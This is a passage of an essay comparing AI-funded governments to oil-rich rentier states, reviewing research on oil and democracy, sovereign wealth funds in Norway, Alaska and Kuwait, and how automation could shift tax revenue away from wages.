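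## Oil states: governments that do not depend on their workers

Governments, like employers, need people, mainly as taxpayers. Voters may find it harder to get anything from a state that no longer needs them. Oil-rich countries are the nearest thing to a test of this, because many of their governments have relied for decades on oil revenue rather than their citizens' work.

Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. The theory builds on the history of England and France, where rulers who tried to raise taxes met demands for representation. A government with oil money doesn't have to ask for taxes. Ross (2001) writes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that it can buy support with public spending, pay for soldiers and police, or keep taxes low so that fewer people demand a say. He cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar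 less accountable to the merchants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, because it would have less reason to educate its people or keep them productive. AI could also replace soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and officials, who use their own judgement when they apply laws. Some writers call the result the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that seems to leave many countries poorer and less free than their natural resources would suggest. They expect governments and companies to stop investing in people once AI offers a better return.

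### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was, and tested whether fuel exports as a share of the economy predicted the score five years later. He accounted for the earlier score, income, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lost 1.5 points because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money from it goes to private producers.

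Oil did much less harm in richer countries. Ross estimated that an oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

The evidence that taxes explain the pattern is weaker. Countries that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this removed only 17 percent of oil's effect, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Ross's measure also counts taxes on company profits as ordinary taxes. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would therefore be classed as a normal taxing state in his data, so his test can't show whether it would behave like one.

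A more basic problem is that Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross did this in a check he reports in a footnote, and oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They also looked at 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. Only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose, and 19 became more democratic.

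In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that the curse began around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the oil fields or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross point out that Haber and Menaldo's case-by-case analysis has no control group. Oil countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but much more slowly than other countries. After 1980, countries with little or no oil moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

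The effect after 1980 also appears when each country is compared with its own past, but its size is uncertain. If the change dates from 1980, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it dates from 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think government control of oil profits was the cause, but say they can't prove it.

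Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic, and the record in Africa and Southeast Asia is mixed. Smith and Waldner think any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they see survivorship bias, because a comparison includes the small oil monarchies that lasted as independent states but misses similar ones that didn't. They suggest that oil may have helped new democracies last in some regions.

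Since the 1970s, government-controlled oil money has probably helped some autocracies survive, but a stronger claim would go too far.

None of this evidence suggests that oil turns established democracies into autocracies, and Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on democracies. That is encouraging for today's rich countries, but the democracies in these studies all depended on their people's work.

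### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

Several proposals for sharing AI wealth involve a public fund, like the one Imas prefers to cash transfers. Oil has already produced such funds under very different governments:

| | Norway | Alaska | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and oil | Parliament since 1814 and votes for all adults by 1913; oil discovered in 1969 | Elected state government since 1959; largest field discovered in 1968 | Oil exports since 1946; first national parliament in 1963 |
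| Who controls the fund | The central bank, under rules that parliament approves | A state corporation whose trustees the governor appoints | A government authority that may not publish its holdings |
| What citizens get | Public services | A yearly dividend ($1,000 in 2025) and no state income tax | Government jobs, subsidies and no income tax |
| How they can enforce it | Elections | Elections, but not the courts | Hardly at all since 2024 |

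Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. The country had a working democracy and an honest civil service before it had oil, which is probably the main reason the money didn't corrupt its politics. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax and a 25 percent sales tax, so their government has never stopped depending on them.

Alaskans have received a dividend from the state's oil fund every year since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising full dividends, but the legislature kept paying less. Voters, who have a personal stake in the dividend, have kept it in place but have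 not been able to guarantee its size.

Kuwait's emir closed parliament in 1986. When Iraq invaded in 1990, he fled and needed support from both the opposition and foreign allies, so he promised to restore parliament. Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. In May 2024 a later emir, who did not need citizens' support, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Autocrats can provide generous welfare without a parliament. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in his first years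 in power. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make rulers less afraid of revolt.

### How much revenue depends on wages

In the United States, payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue and the individual income tax about half, though part of the income tax falls on investments. Figures for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* allow a fuller estimate. Employees receive 51.9 percent of the value the economy produces and pay 37.0 percent of it in tax. The rest goes to owners and the self-employed, who pay 19.6 percent. Consumption taxes add 19.6 percent to the price of private purchases. If the labour share halves and tax rates stay the same, revenue changes as follows:

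| Revenue per €100 of output | Today | Labour share halved |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | €19.2 | €9.6 |
| Taxes on capital | €9.4 | €14.5 |
| Taxes on consumption | €16.0 | €16.0 |
| **Total** | **€44.6** | **€40.1** |

Total revenue falls by only a tenth as a share of the economy, and growth of about 11 percent would make up the loss in euros. But labour's share of that revenue drops from 43 percent to 24 percent. The estimate overstates consumption tax revenue by treating all private output as taxed consumption, so labour's true share today is probably closer to half.

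The loss is much larger if the new profits go to foreign owners who pay no tax in Europe and spend their money elsewhere. Total revenue then falls by a third, to about €30 per €100 of output. Most countries have no leading AI company, so many could lose their old tax base without gaining a new one.

The paper itself studies a smaller change, in which machines take over another 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks. Output grows by 12 percent. If public services grow as much as people want, the deficit still rises by 0.87 percent of output, because income has moved to owners, who pay lower tax rates. If the government freezes services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.54 percent of output. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

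In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) thinks fears for the tax base are overstated and advises governments not to redesign taxes around a fall in labour income that may not come. The European figures partly support her, since even a large fall would be manageable if governments could tax the profits. The greater danger is that people would lose leverage, because a government could balance its budget while depending on them much less.

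### What could replace wage taxes

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect governments to change their main source of revenue twice. As wages shrink, governments would rely mainly on consumption taxes, which reach people's spending whether the money comes from work or wealth. Later, if AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption, governments would have to tax the AI capital itself. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. If AI capital worth $1 trillion grew by 10 percent a year, the tax would raise $40 billion in the first year, and the capital would still grow by about 6 percent.

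A government funded by consumption taxes still depends on people who spend money, though a few rich owners might do most of the spending. One funded by AI capital is much closer to an oil state. Korinek and Lockwood also recommend preparing early with public wealth funds and broad ownership of AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* mentions a related proposal, by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, for a tax that would give the public shares in AI companies. Norway's experience suggests that governments should create a public wealth fund while voters can still set its rules.

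Governments may find AI profits harder to collect than oil profits, because an oil field can't move. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that capital is far more mobile than labour and that taxing it may require international cooperation. If AI companies kept most of their profits, as foreign oil companies did before the 1970s, the government wouldn't become a rentier state. Citizens would instead face companies richer than the government meant to regulate them.

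### Where the comparison breaks down

Even a rich oil state needs people to run its oil fields and serve in its army. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil money on the military. In late 1978 a fairly small group of oil workers went on strike and stopped Iran's exports, which cut off the state's income. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's government fell. AI that ran the oil fields and the army would have removed both dangers to the regime.

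In the Gulf monarchies, foreigners who can't vote do most of the private-sector work, so these states already have something like a workforce without political claims. Citizens there live comfortably, but oil income per citizen is high, and rulers still rely on the loyalty of citizens, who hold many of the government jobs. The rulers of a large country whose officials were mostly AI systems would have less reason to be generous to their citizens.

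Foreign powers also constrain oil states, which need buyers for their oil and often need protection. Countries with advanced AI would still have rivals, but rivalry could hurt their citizens if governments saw spending on people as taking money from defence.

Oil has rarely destroyed a strong democracy, so the oil comparison overstates the near-term risk to established democracies. It may understate the risk from full automation, because oil has never replaced the police, the tax office and most of the workforce at once.

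### Would governments slow automation to protect their revenue?

A government can lose money when AI replaces a single worker. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* puts the tax on a worker at about a third of what the worker costs the employer. Suppose a worker costs €60,000, of which €20,000 is tax, and AI does the job for €20,000. The firm makes €40,000 more and pays perhaps €8,000 of that in tax. The government loses €12,000, before counting any tax the AI supplier pays, and may also owe the worker benefits. If she soon finds a similar job, the government ends up with more money than before.

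Across the whole economy, automation usually raises tax revenue. In the European scenario with 12 percent growth, wages rise by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent, so tax revenue from the two together rises by 9 to 10 percent. Revenue grows more slowly than output but is still higher than it would be without automation. This gives a finance minister a reason to raise taxes on capital and very little reason to block AI. The case for blocking it is stronger where wages fall or the profits go abroad.

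Weak tax collection could turn some business owners against AI. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) describes an economy in which AI eliminates skilled jobs and people buy necessities before luxuries. Suppose basic wages buy the first 100 products, and each product costs its owner half its price to make. A 40 percent tax on profits, paid out as a basic income, lets everyone afford 125 products. The owner who makes the 125th wants that tax, because otherwise he would have no customers. If the government can collect only 30 percent, people can afford just 118, and he would rather restrict AI to preserve a middle class that buys from him.

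But makers of necessities can sell to everyone, with or without a middle class. In Saint-Paul's model, these producers outbid the others when owners compete by lobbying, and if lobbying also sets the tax, AI is introduced with no redistribution. Fiscal limits therefore slow automation only if the owners who need a middle class control policy.

Fiscal pressure seems more likely to speed automation than to slow it. Governments with large debts want growth, and they compete for AI companies that could pay taxes elsewhere. Once those companies supply much of the budget, restricting them cuts the government's own income. A finance ministry short of money would also have a reason to replace officials, whose ability to refuse orders is one of the remaining checks on the state. In the European model, when private firms automate 5 percent of tasks and services stay frozen, the budget improves by 1.29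 percent of output, or by 1.78 percent if public services are automated at the same pace.
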